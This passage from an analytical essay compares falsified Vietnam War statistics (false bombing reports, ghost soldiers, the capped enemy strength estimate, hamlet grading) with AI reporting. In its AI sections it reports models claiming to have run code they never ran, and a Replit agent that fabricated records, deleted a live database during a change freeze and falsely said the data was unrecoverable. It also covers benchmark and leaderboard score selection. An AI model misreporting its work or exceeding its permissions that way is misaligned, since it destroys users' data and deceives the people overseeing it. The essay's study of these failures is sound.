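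Ryan told the House Armed Services Committee on 12 June 1972 that 28 missions, comprising 147 sorties out of some 25,000, had broken the rules. (Lavelle thought the number was under 20.) Investigators had checked the reports of only three of the 28 missions, and all three were false, according to the hearing record, *Unauthorized Bombing of Military Targets in North Vietnam* (1972). Short accounts of the affair tend to treat the number of disputed strikes as the number of false reports. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, gives the Air Force's case as 28 unauthorised bombings with reports falsified to conceal them. In March 1973 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, J. Fred Buzhardt, told the Senate that the government could prove an absence of enemy fire on only one mission, the Dong Hoi raid. Pilots often failed to notice ground fire, so the shooting reported on the other missions might have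 happened.

It is also less clear than in Menu whom the reports deceived. Slay doubted that anyone above the rank of sergeant read the form, which went into a computer on punch cards. He also had Gabriel send him a second, detailed account of what had really happened on each mission. Clodfelter says that from early February these accounts went up through Abrams and Laird to Nixon, and that they covered 70 per cent of the disputed strikes. If so, the false forms misled mainly those who relied on the official record.

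Historians and officials still dispute whether Lavelle had authority for the strikes. Clodfelter, who wants Congress to restore Lavelle's rank, argues that he did. Lavelle said Laird told him in November 1971 to make the most of the authority he had. The White House tapes are better evidence because they do not depend on memory. On 3 February 1972, Nixon told the American ambassador to Saigon that Abrams "can hit SAM [surface-to-air missile] sites, period" and should not talk about it. In June, after the House hearing, Nixon told Kissinger privately that Lavelle had received "a bad rap", then told the press that Lavelle had exceeded his authority.

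Some evidence points the other way. Nixon's instruction came after the Dong Hoi raid and covered missile sites, but Lavelle's aircraft had also hit airfields, radars and heavy guns. In January the Joint Chiefs had told Abrams that a raid on a radar at Moc Chau broke the rules and that he should not repeat it. Lavelle told the House that some of his interpretations were "probably beyond the literal intention of the rules". On balance, his superiors seem to have encouraged a broad reading and later approved part of what he was doing, but they did not authorize all 28 missions. Authority for a strike would also not have made a false report of it true. When the Inspector General showed him the false reports, Lavelle stopped the strikes, and the same day he asked three men to find a way to continue them and report them accurately. They could not find one, which is consistent with Clodfelter's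 complaint about the form, but also with the suspicion that an accurate report would have shown a breach of the rules.

Lavelle retired as a major general, two ranks below the one he had held. In 2010 President Obama endorsed a Pentagon request to restore him to full general, but the Senate committee refused it. Congress raised him one rank in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, following a 2015 committee report. Clodfelter objects that neither body examined documents that stayed classified until late 2015.

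### Soldiers who existed only on paper

South Vietnam's "ghost" soldiers, who were listed on full pay but absent, are a simpler case of falsification. Westmoreland put them at 10 per cent of nominal strength and Vann at 20. The commanders who listed these men knew they were not there, so the false entries were not a matter of interpretation. Here the falsification came from below, from commanders who made money from it. It deceived the government in Saigon and then the Americans, who adopted South Vietnam's official totals as their own.

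Moïse doubts that anyone could know the true share of ghosts, and thinks it must have varied between branches and from year to year, which could badly distort the trend. The official strength of South Vietnam's forces rose by about 150,000, from 819,219 at the end of 1968 to 969,256 a year later. If ghosts made up 10 per cent of the first total and 20 per cent of the second, the real increase was only about 38,000. Applying the American guesses of 10 and 20 per cent to successive years is only an illustration, but MACV had no roll-call of its own that could have ruled those shares out.

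### Rebuilding the bombing figures

After repeated embarrassments before Congress, the Pentagon assigned Air Force Major General Raymond Furlong to establish what American aircraft had done and where. His studies tabulated attack sorties and bomb tonnage by month from 1964 to 1973 for South Vietnam, North Vietnam, Cambodia and two parts of Laos. The Air Force's summaries for 1969 had placed every Menu strike in South Vietnam, but the new tables listed 70,531 tons for Cambodia that year.

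Moïse considers these the best statistics now available on the air war, but they leave out an Air Force squadron that flew in South Vietnamese markings until May 1964, and apparently most or all of the munitions from helicopters, gunships and cargo planes. Accounts of individual raids still conflict. Nalty reports that 59 B-52s bombed on the first night of Menu, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 48.

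Furlong could correct the Menu figures, presumably because the system had kept a true account alongside the false one. Commanders needed to know what they had bombed, so the secure messages recorded it. Nobody could do the same for Schwarzkopf's 250 or the ghost soldiers, because no accurate count had ever existed. Whether an overseer can repair a falsified record depends largely on whether the people who falsified it needed the truth themselves.

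### AI models that report work they have not done

The closest AI counterpart to an invented body count is a model's statement that it ran a test or calculation when it did not. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, a study of an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering. In the study, o3 had no tool for running code. When asked for a large random prime number, it gave a number that was not prime and described a program it claimed to have used to generate and check it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. In other conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

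In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. By his account, the agent filled a database with some 4,000 fictional people and misreported test results. It then deleted the live database during a freeze on changes and told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and apologised. The false statement about recovery may have been the most dangerous, since a user who believed it would have given up on data he could still recover.

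OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025 gives rates for the kind of behaviour these anecdotes describe. OpenAI checked a sample of conversations typical of ChatGPT's real use for answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. It flagged 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. Even at the lower rate, a million responses would include 21,000 flagged ones. OpenAI also reports that when it removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes occasional cases in which the model misstated the output of a tool that had failed or returned something unexpected.

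All these statements fail the second test, since no honest reading of "I ran the code" covers a conversation in which no code ran. The first test is harder to apply, because it is unclear what it means for a model to know that a statement is false. One approach is to check what information the model had when it wrote the statement. In the prime-number case, the conversation contained no tool and no output from one, so o3's claim contradicted the conversation. This is fairly weak evidence that o3 knew the claim was false, because models learn from text in which people who present such numbers have usually run the code. o3 may have produced the sentence because it is common in such text.

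A model's written reasoning is better evidence, when it is available. If a model writes in its reasoning that a search failed, then reports results from that search in its answer, it represented the truth but stated something else. The wing at Udorn similarly had the crew's message but reported artillery fire anyway. However, the reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so the lack of any mention of the failure does not show that the model was merely mistaken.

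A model's later account of its own motives is much weaker evidence. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", as a person might after deleting a database, but nothing else suggests that this describes what happened inside the model. Transluce pointed out that o3's reasoning is typically discarded between turns, so a model asked how it got an answer may have no record to consult and can only compose a plausible account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal steps by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach. That explanation was false, though the model probably had no access to the steps it had used.

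An overseer can often catch a false report without determining whether the agent knew it was false. The software that runs an agent usually logs every tool the agent calls, so a programmer can compare "all tests passed" with the log and find that no test ran. Whether the agent knew matters more when the overseer decides what to do next, since a model that misreports out of confusion may need better information about its own actions, while one that had the truth and stated something else needs different training. The log also has to be outside the agent's control. Knight's superiors could have read his station's records every day and found only the false coordinates they had asked for. Similarly, if a company instructed its model to give customers or regulators a false account, a test of whether the model followed instructions would count that account as a success.

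## Changing what is counted in enemy strength and in AI scores

A programmer who compares an agent's report with the log will catch a test that never ran. The same check is no use against a total whose entries are all in order but from which the reporter has dropped a category. In October 1967 MACV's total for enemy strength in South Vietnam fell by 59,988, about a fifth, in a single month. Any such change has two parts:

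R₂ − R₁ = (change within the categories kept) − (size of the categories dropped)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reported totals before and after. Only the first part has anything to do with the enemy. MACV's figures for guerrillas and support troops actually rose that month. The total fell because MACV had stopped including the village militias and the Viet Cong's political organisation.

### How the order of battle lost two categories

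In January 1966 the order of battle had four parts. Moïse gives them as 79,600 regular combat troops, 16,911 support personnel, 103,573 irregulars (village guerrillas and part-time militias) and 39,175 "political", meaning the Communist Party and the administrators of areas the Viet Cong ran. MACV's analysts spent nearly all their time on the regulars. They kept the political figure at 39,175 until October 1967. They raised the figure for irregulars once, to 112,760 in May 1966, and then left it unchanged too. These two figures, which Moïse thinks did not even deserve to be called guesses, made up just over half of MACV's official total of 297,000 in mid-1967.

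MACV's own intelligence staff knew by early 1967 that these figures were far too low. By May their chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, had new estimates that roughly doubled the political figure and raised those for guerrillas and militias by more than half. That would have put the total at about 390,000 or higher. Westmoreland, worried about the press, Congress and the President, blocked the change and ordered his staff to reconsider.

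Harold Ford's CIA history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, follows the dispute from the agency's side. Ford had worked on Vietnam at the CIA and sympathizes with its analysts, but he is open about how the agency backed down. In May 1967 the CIA told the State Department that the true total was probably around 500,000. One analyst, Sam Adams, had put it at 600,000. At conferences that summer, MACV's officers argued for the lowest figures they could defend, and even those implied a total well over 400,000. McChristian's successor, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his staff that headquarters "will not accept a figure in excess of the current strength figure".

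On 20 August Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, sent a cable recommending that the militias be left out of the enemy total entirely. He wrote that including them would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the press had been working with about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and he warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the increase.

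In September George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, Richard Helms, took a team to Saigon to settle the matter. On the 10th he cabled that Westmoreland had in effect ordered a ceiling of 300,000. He gave way on the 14th. The two sides agreed on 249,000 for the enemy's forces, listed 85,000 political cadres separately and gave no number for the militias. Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered the compromise. Helms said in 1992 that he had wanted an agreed figure and had not much cared what it was. MACV's September summary, the last to use the old categories, showed 295,840, and the October summary showed 235,852.

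The new total soon reached people who did not know about the bargain. According to Ford, MACV announced that enemy strength had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000. A national intelligence estimate of 13 November listed at most 208,000 enemy soldiers and guerrillas, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 troops in the previous year's estimate. Its drafters explained that the categories had changed and that the enemy's whole strength was "of course considerably greater", but they put this in the discussion, well after the table of seemingly firm numbers. Ford doubts that the explanation made much impression on senior readers.

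### Whether the militias belonged in the total

MACV had a reasonable case, because the militias were part-time, varied a great deal from village to village and left little reliable evidence of their numbers. MACV officers also argued that the militias contributed little to the enemy's war effort. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification agency, called them "low-grade part-time hamlet self-defense forces". Even R. Jack Smith, the head of the CIA's intelligence directorate, thought the evidence for the higher figure was "spongy" and the compromise was sensible.

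The CIA's analysts replied that the enemy commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, assigned irregulars an extremely important role, and that the Viet Cong quite often used them in combat. The agency's Saigon station added that uniformed, full-time troops in the allied armies did much of the work that part-timers did for the Viet Cong. Leaving the part-timers out therefore made the two sides' strengths hard to compare.

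There was also a bookkeeping problem, which seems to me the most damaging for MACV, though nobody pressed it hard in 1967.

The body count included militiamen killed in firefights. MACV's strategy depended on comparing the body count with enemy strength, but if militiamen were not part of that strength while alive, their deaths should not have reduced it. In March 1968 a general briefed President Johnson's outside advisers on the enemy's heavy losses. Arthur Goldberg, one of the advisers, asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?" after he compared those losses with MACV's estimate of enemy strength and saw that hardly anyone could be left.

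Reporting the militias on a separate line, with a wide range and a warning, would have been reasonable. MACV's reasons for giving no number look weaker given the cables, in which Abrams and others worried more about reporters than about definitions. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the 300,000 ceiling in Saigon, later told a CIA colleague that "of course" he had not believed it. In an annotated bibliography, Moïse rejects the political scientist James Wirtz's view that differing definitions of a combatant caused the dispute. The figures for regular troops support Moïse, since both sides agreed that regulars counted as combatants.

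### The regulars at Tet, and the libel suit

In August 1967 Davidson told his officers that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced the enemy was weakening. Within months the pressure for lower figures was also affecting estimates of North Vietnamese regulars, just as Hanoi was sending many of them south. On 31 January 1968, when the Tet Offensive struck cities across South Vietnam, the order of battle listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units. Within a month MACV's analysts had quietly raised the figure to 77,800. By July they put the January strength at 93,501, which meant the original report had missed about two in five of the men.

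Moïse thinks an accurate figure might have led commanders to take warnings of an offensive more seriously. But it might not have been enough. When the CIA's Saigon station sent such a warning in December, Carver, in Washington, told the White House that the warning's assumptions looked questionable.

In January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy*, a documentary built largely on Adams's charges, and Westmoreland sued the network, Adams and several CBS employees for libel. McChristian and Colonel Gains Hawkins, who had run MACV's order of battle section, both testified that the ceiling had been artificial. Westmoreland withdrew the suit in February 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury, so the jury never ruled on whether the documentary was true. CBS neither paid him nor retracted anything, but stated that it had never meant to call him unpatriotic or disloyal. Moïse finds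 the documentary convincing on the distortion of the estimates but wrong to suggest that the President was uninformed. Walt Rostow had warned Johnson that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate. As with the secret bombing of Cambodia, most of the people who lacked the facts were outside the chain of command.

### When a hamlet was "completed"

An official can also keep a category and change what qualifies for it. Under the Strategic Hamlet Program of 1962–63, the South Vietnamese government, with American money and advice, tried to gather villagers into fortified settlements meant to keep guerrillas out. A completed hamlet was supposed to have a fence and ditch, a trained and armed militia, an elected council and no remaining Viet Cong organisation. By the end of September 1962 the government claimed 3,225 completed hamlets, housing about a third of the country's people. By the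 following summer it claimed more than 7,000.

Province chiefs were under heavy pressure to produce hamlets quickly, and many reported a hamlet as complete when little more than the fence was up. After the government fell in November 1963, officials found that many hamlets reported as complete had no working defences or existed mainly on paper. Moïse cites the number of strategic hamlets built as a statistic that measured effort instead of results. Even as a measure of effort it was inconsistent, because a hamlet on the 1963 list might have taken much less work than one on the 1962 list. Separate counts of fences, militias and councils would have shown that the standard for a complete hamlet had loosened.

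### Publishing the best of many scores

The simplest way to choose what counts in an AI score is to run many tests and publish one. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

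This raises scores even if the variants are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 70, and each test is equally likely to give 65, 70 or 75. One test gives 70 on average. Two tests have nine equally likely pairs of results, and the higher result is 75 in five of them, 70 in three and 65 in one. The average of the higher result is

(5 × 75 + 3 × 70 + 1 × 65) / 9 = 72.2

The best of three tests averages 73.3 and the best of ten averages 74.9, although the model has not improved and each published score is a real result. Brigade commanders who sent units back to recount the dead got a similar effect by discarding low counts.

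Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, a difference well within the margins of error, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but anyone allowed to submit two copies could repeat the experiment.

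It does not show how much Meta gained. Meta's 27 variants presumably differed in quality, so the best score probably reflected both quality and luck, and the researchers could not see the private scores. Companies also have good reasons to test variants before a release. The simplest way to correct for the luck is to choose a variant using one set of votes and publish its score from a fresh set. Singh and colleagues go further and want the site to publish every score, without letting companies withdraw any.

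### What system cards leave out

If a company reports only the best of ten test results, readers can't correct for this unless they know there were ten. Companies seldom disclose in system cards how many versions of a model they tried, or which benchmarks they ran and then left out. They also sometimes release a model without a card. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card about six weeks later. A tally of risks from published cards therefore covers only the models that companies have chosen to document so far.

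Developers disclose some omissions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that the model scored 74.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A note lists 23 problems left out of the score because their solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's systems. The same month, InfoQ's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.1 Improves Refactoring and Safety* (2025) reported that the rival model scored 74.5 per cent, a figure Anthropic calculated on all 500 problems.

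GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points depends on the 23 missing problems. If it had failed them all, its score would have been about 71.5 per cent, and it needed to solve 16 of them to stay ahead of Claude. The actual effect was probably smaller. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such exclusions as fairly common, and Epoch, a research group that runs its own tests, also leaves out 16 problems. Dropping those 16 would move the score of a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, only from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent. OpenAI's list at least lets anyone make this calculation, which MACV's readers could not do for the militias. But the headline figure circulates without its note, much as the table in the November 1967 estimate did.

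### Redrawn risk thresholds

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each one triggers. Changing a framework can change a model's rating while the model stays the same. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its first framework, from 2023, and in 2024 rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because of persuasion alone. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories, saying that it would handle the risk through its usage policies and other rules. Under OpenAI's current categories, a model could become much more persuasive without any change in its rating. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

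Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025. Its framework required stronger security for models above a certain level of danger, and the company revised that security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The timing invites suspicion, though a company is also most likely to find faults in a standard when it is about to use it. Both companies published their changes, but readers told that a model "meets the standard" still need to know which version, just as readers of the 1963 hamlet figures needed to know what "completed" meant that month.

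### Telling retirement from omission

Measures become outdated, and an overseer who forbids any change will get useless figures. The best test of a change is whether the reporter gives figures for the same date under both the old and new methods, or publishes enough for others to calculate them. If MACV had printed October's total under the old categories beside the new one, nobody could have mistaken the difference for soldiers who had died or left. The equivalent for a safety framework is to rate the next model under both the old and new versions.

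Another useful test is whether the stated reason for a change would still hold if the change had moved the figure the other way. The claim that the evidence on militias is poor passes, because poor evidence can make an estimate too high or too low. Abrams's concern that the press would draw the wrong conclusion fails, because he would not have worried about this if the total had been lower.

OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 does fairly well on both counts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance because a programmer had not guessed the name of a function that the instructions never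 mentioned. That is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full 500. (The 59.4 per cent is not a share of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only the problems its model found hard.)

OpenAI also found that models had seen some answers in training. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original fix when given a problem's number or part of its description. OpenAI had a motive to drop the test, since Anthropic held the top score of 80.9 per cent. But the faults affected every company's models, OpenAI's evidence of leaked answers covered its own model, and the benchmark stayed public.

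Later scores support OpenAI's view. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archive of results from the outside tester Vals AI, shows Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent on 1 September. That leaves 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible as written. Better programming could explain some of these passes, but it could not easily explain how the model supplied a function name that appears nowhere in the instructions. Memory of the published answers is a more likely explanation.

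In February OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public problems. Software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It did so on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

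The reasons again concerned the test rather than anyone's score, and some of the faults had made models look better than they were. This time, OpenAI named no successor and asked others to build one. It uses such results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and for those decisions the lack of a successor matters more than the loss of a ranking. Until a new benchmark exists, the old ones can still be used to compare models if companies keep reporting the scores along with the benchmarks' known faults.

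## Errors from grading and adding up

Even when nobody drops a category, somebody has to turn thousands of observations into one number. In Vietnam that number was usually the share of South Vietnam's people living under government control, which came from the monthly grades of the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). The percentage could mislead even if every adviser filled in the forms honestly, because the grading and the adding up introduced errors.

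### How eighteen marks became one letter

From 1967 to 1969 the district adviser filled in a worksheet for each hamlet every month. It had 18 indicators, nine on security (such as the local guerrilla unit and the hamlet's defence plan) and nine on development (such as schools and public works). The adviser graded each indicator from A, the best, to E, the worst, and rated confidence in each group of three grades from 1 to 5. According to NARA, the system counted an A as 5 and an E as 1, added up the 18 marks and converted the total back into a letter.

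| Grade | Total marks | Average mark | MACV's description, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81–90 | 4.50–5.00 | Viet Cong remnants driven out, no incidents |
| B | 63–80 | 3.50–4.49 | Only desperation raids possible |
| C | 45–62 | 2.50–3.49 | Infrequent harassment, some sniping and mining on the roads in |
| D | 27–44 | 1.50–2.49 | Viet Cong active at night, some taxation and terrorism |
| E | 18–26 | 1.00–1.49 | Viet Cong effective, government programmes absent or just beginning |

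A hamlet that the Viet Cong controlled received no marks and was counted as "VC". MACV called grades A, B and C "relatively secure" and grades D and E "contested", so the most important boundary was between 44 and 45 marks. A hamlet could cross that boundary if its rating changed by one step on one indicator.

MACV's guide to the grades gives an example of a hamlet that is fairly safe but poor. Its security marks are three As, four Bs and two Cs, which come to 37 out of 45. Its development marks are two Cs, four Ds and three Es, which come to 17. The total is 54, the average is exactly 3, and the hamlet gets a C.

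A hamlet with these scores reversed, 17 for security and 37 for development, has decent schools and clinics, but its security alone would earn a D. It also totals 54 and gets a C, so it counts as relatively secure. At the extreme, a hamlet with an E on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators would score 9 + 36 = 45, just enough for a C. Few such hamlets can have existed, since schools seldom do well where guerrillas are in charge, but the formula did not rule them out.

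Readers could have told the two hamlets apart from the separate security and development grades that MACV published in its full monthly report, but not from the combined grade. The computer also stored how confident advisers were in their grades, but the combined grade gave a guess as much weight as a grade the adviser was sure of.

### What the national percentage measured

The headline figure was the share of the total population living in hamlets graded A, B or C. Moïse has collected the grades for five dates, so one can calculate the share of hamlets with those grades as well as the share of people.

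| | Hamlets rated | A–C, share of hamlets | Population (millions) | A–C, share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 40% | 13.1 | 55% |
| January 1968 | 11,846 | 45% | 13.7 | 62% |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 40% | 13.7 | 56% |
| January 1969 | 11,347 | 60% | 10.8 | 70% |
| January 1970 | 11,340 | 81% | 16.7 | 90% |

In January 1968, just before the Tet Offensive, the government could claim 62 per cent of the people or 45 per cent of the hamlets. Both figures are correct. They differ because hamlets graded A to C averaged about 1,600 people and the rest about 800. An official deciding where to build clinics would want the share of people, but a commander wondering how much of the countryside the enemy could move through would probably learn more from the share of hamlets.

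The share of people living in secure hamlets could also rise when people fled. Moïse notes that almost the whole population had left some Viet Cong areas, mainly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling. Suppose a district has ten hamlets of 1,000 people and five are secure, so the share is 50 per cent. If shelling drives half the people in the other five hamlets into the secure ones, the share rises to 75 per cent (7,500 out of 10,000), even though the government has gained no hamlets and now has 2,500 refugees to feed.

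Leaving out unrated hamlets also raised the government's reported share. In January 1969 its share of rated hamlets was 60 per cent, up from 45 per cent a year earlier. The tables leave out 1,668 hamlets that the report listed as "Other", in most cases probably because nobody had evaluated them. Including them in the total lowers the share to 53 per cent. Including the 916 such hamlets from January 1968 lowers that month's share to 42 per cent, so the gain over the year is 11 points instead of 15. MACV's own definitions put "Other" hamlets with the contested ones, so the lower figures follow its rules more closely.

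The population base changed much more. Between January 1968 and January 1969 it fell from 13.7 million to 10.8 million. The number of people in hamlets graded A to C also fell, from 8.5 million to 7.5 million, but their share of the population rose from 62 to 70 per cent. The average population of a B hamlet in the tables dropped from about 1,900 to 1,150, while that of a VC hamlet dropped only from about 710 to 660. South Vietnam had not lost three million people, so the 1969 figure most likely left out many town-dwellers, who lived mostly in places with good grades.

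The January 1970 figure certainly includes towns, and the population counted grew by 5.9 million. If all the additional people lived in places graded A to C, removing them would lower the government's share from 90 to 84 per cent. The towns could therefore account for at most 6 of the 20 points gained since January 1969. The government's share of hamlets, which the towns hardly affect, also rose by about 20 points. So the improvement in the grades did not come from the change in the population counted, but anyone who quoted "70 per cent to 90 per cent" was comparing two different populations.

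Adding A, B and C together also hid how firm the control was. In January 1969, 62 per cent of the hamlets in the "secure" group were graded only C. Fewer than 4 per cent of hamlets were graded A on each of the five dates. Moïse connects this with a policy that officials called "fast-and-thin" pacification, which prioritised at least superficial control of many hamlets over deeper control of a few. The headline figure counted a C the same as an A, so it was unlikely to discourage this policy.

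One error came from the list of hamlets. If the Viet Cong (VC) ran a community completely, the South Vietnamese government might not recognise it as a hamlet, which left it out of the count of VC hamlets. During 1967 the Americans found hundreds of hamlets missing from the government's lists and added them. Each VC hamlet they added lowered the government's share, so better records could look like a setback even though nothing had changed on the ground.

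Moïse thinks inflated grades were a more important source of bias than any gap in the list. American and Vietnamese officers whose careers depended on good grades could influence the grades, and often did. No choice of denominator would have removed this bias. He still considers the HES more realistic than the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength. It did show the losses of early 1968, when the government's share of hamlets fell by nearly 5 percentage points between January and May.

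### A computer takes over the grading

A field check in 1967 found that advisers were not all grading by the same standard. The Pentagon's analysts responded with a new version of the system, official from January 1970, in which advisers answered multiple-choice questions and a program in Saigon worked out the grades. The National Archives' *List of Documentation*, which reproduces MACV's manuals for the system, lists 139 questions for 1970 and 165 from January 1971. Advisers answered 25 of the 165 every month and reviewed the other 140 every quarter.

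On the old worksheet, advisers had to grade categories as broad as "internal security activities". One of the new questions was whether the people most at risk from the Viet Cong, such as local officials, slept in their own homes at night. The possible answers ranged from yes to "more than 90%" leaving for somewhere safer. Two advisers could still choose different answers, but they would be judging the same fact.

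The program graded the answers using a method based on Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities given new evidence. Experts had estimated how likely each answer was in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. For each aspect of a hamlet, such as law enforcement, the program multiplied the estimates for all the answers to find which grade fitted them best. Here is an invented case with two answers, starting from five equally likely grades.

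| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the answer "nobody enforces the law after dark" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Chance of the answer "police present by day" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Probability of the grade (product ÷ 0.19) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

If A counts as 5 and E as 1, the average grade, weighted by probability, is 2.53, which rounds to 3, a C. If the experts had estimated the chance of the first answer at 0.09 instead of 0.10 for a B hamlet, and at 0.36 instead of 0.35 for an E hamlet, the average would have been 2.49, which rounds to 2, a D. Nobody could estimate such chances to within a hundredth, so for hamlets near the boundary between two grades, the result was partly arbitrary.

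The program graded 19 aspects of each hamlet in this way and then combined them in stages, first into broader grades such as "enemy military" and finally into one overall rating. In 1971 MACV changed how the grades were combined, so that development could affect the overall rating only if it was well above or below security. This solved much of the problem of the swapped hamlet. MACV also handled this change better than the 1967 change to the order of battle, because the computer kept calculating the 1970 rating alongside the new one.

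Under the first system, advisers could know the whole scoring method, since they gave the marks themselves and anyone could add up 18 numbers. According to the manuals for the second system, advisers had a handbook with the questions, definitions and instructions, and the forms were scored after they reached Saigon. The lists of probabilities were meant for MACV's analysts. An adviser following the normal procedure would not have worked with the weights, which made it hard to aim for a particular grade.

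Although the weights were kept in Saigon, reports meant for use in the field printed the computed grades, so a patient adviser could have noticed which answers changed the grades. Advisers also didn't need the weights to make a hamlet look better, since "yes, adequate" was obviously a better answer than "no". The redesign removed differences in how advisers graded, but an adviser who wanted to give overly favorable answers could still do so.

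One real advantage of central processing was that the computer could compare answers. In September 1970 it found a hamlet in Tay Ninh province whose adviser had reported both misconduct by friendly forces and the absence of any friendly forces. The answers for another hamlet described adequate security operations and frequent terrorism. MACV sent lists of these contradictions back to the districts for correction, but a false answer that agreed with all the others would have passed the check.

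The forms also introduced a new error. Each arrived with the last quarter's answers already printed, and the adviser crossed out only those that had changed. This saved a great deal of copying, but a form left untouched counted as a report of no change, so a reader in Saigon could not tell a rechecked answer from one that nobody had looked at for a year.

The program averaged the scores again, weighted by population, to rate villages, districts, provinces and the nation. A province where everyone lived in C hamlets would score 3, and so would one with half its people in A hamlets and half in E hamlets. The first might need more of everything, while the second needs troops in particular places. MACV's summary report did show how many people were in each grade, with C listed separately from A and B.

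MACV also handled missing grades sensibly, at least on its population maps. When it calculated an area's score, it counted hamlets that nobody had evaluated as between D and E. Some of them were surely better than that, but an adviser could no longer raise the average by failing to rate a bad hamlet.

### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

Planners saw the letter grades but not the scores behind them, and the Air Force used the grades when choosing where to bomb. Decades later, the economists Dell and Querubín (2018) used this as a natural experiment in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*. They reconstructed the scores from the advisers' answers and compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with those just above it. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 would have been nearly identical, but those at 2.49 got a worse grade and, on average, were bombed more.

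The bombing worked against the aims of the people who ordered it. It increased Viet Cong military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups. An ordinary comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets could not have established this, because the Air Force bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong.

The finding shows a flaw in the letter grade, which turned a trivial difference in score into a large difference in treatment. But it also suggests that the advisers' answers contained some real information. Many of the outcomes in the study also came from HES forms, and if advisers had simply invented those answers, hamlets on the two sides of the line should have looked alike afterwards. Consistent optimism among advisers would barely distort the comparison, because it would affect both sides equally. A more worrying possibility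 is that advisers who saw bombs falling on a hamlet concluded that the Viet Cong must be there and answered accordingly.

The political scientists Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) had already used the data for a different purpose in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, to test Kalyvas's theory about where armed groups kill chosen individuals, such as suspected informers. A group rarely needs to do this where it has full control, and it cannot identify or reach its targets where its enemy has full control. Such killings should therefore be most common where the group has the upper hand but not complete control. The HES records for the Viet Cong broadly fitted this pattern.

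Advisers were unlikely to produce a pattern like that by filling in forms at random, and they had no reason to fake support for a theory that did not yet exist. The test is not fully independent, though, because the same adviser reported both the killings and the degree of control. Together, the two studies suggest that the answers contained a good deal of truth about differences between hamlets. Neither study shows that the national percentage was accurate. If all 12,000 hamlets were graded somewhat too high, a researcher could still learn by comparing them, but an official could not tell whether the true figure was 70 or 90 per cent.

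### Whether to add up at all

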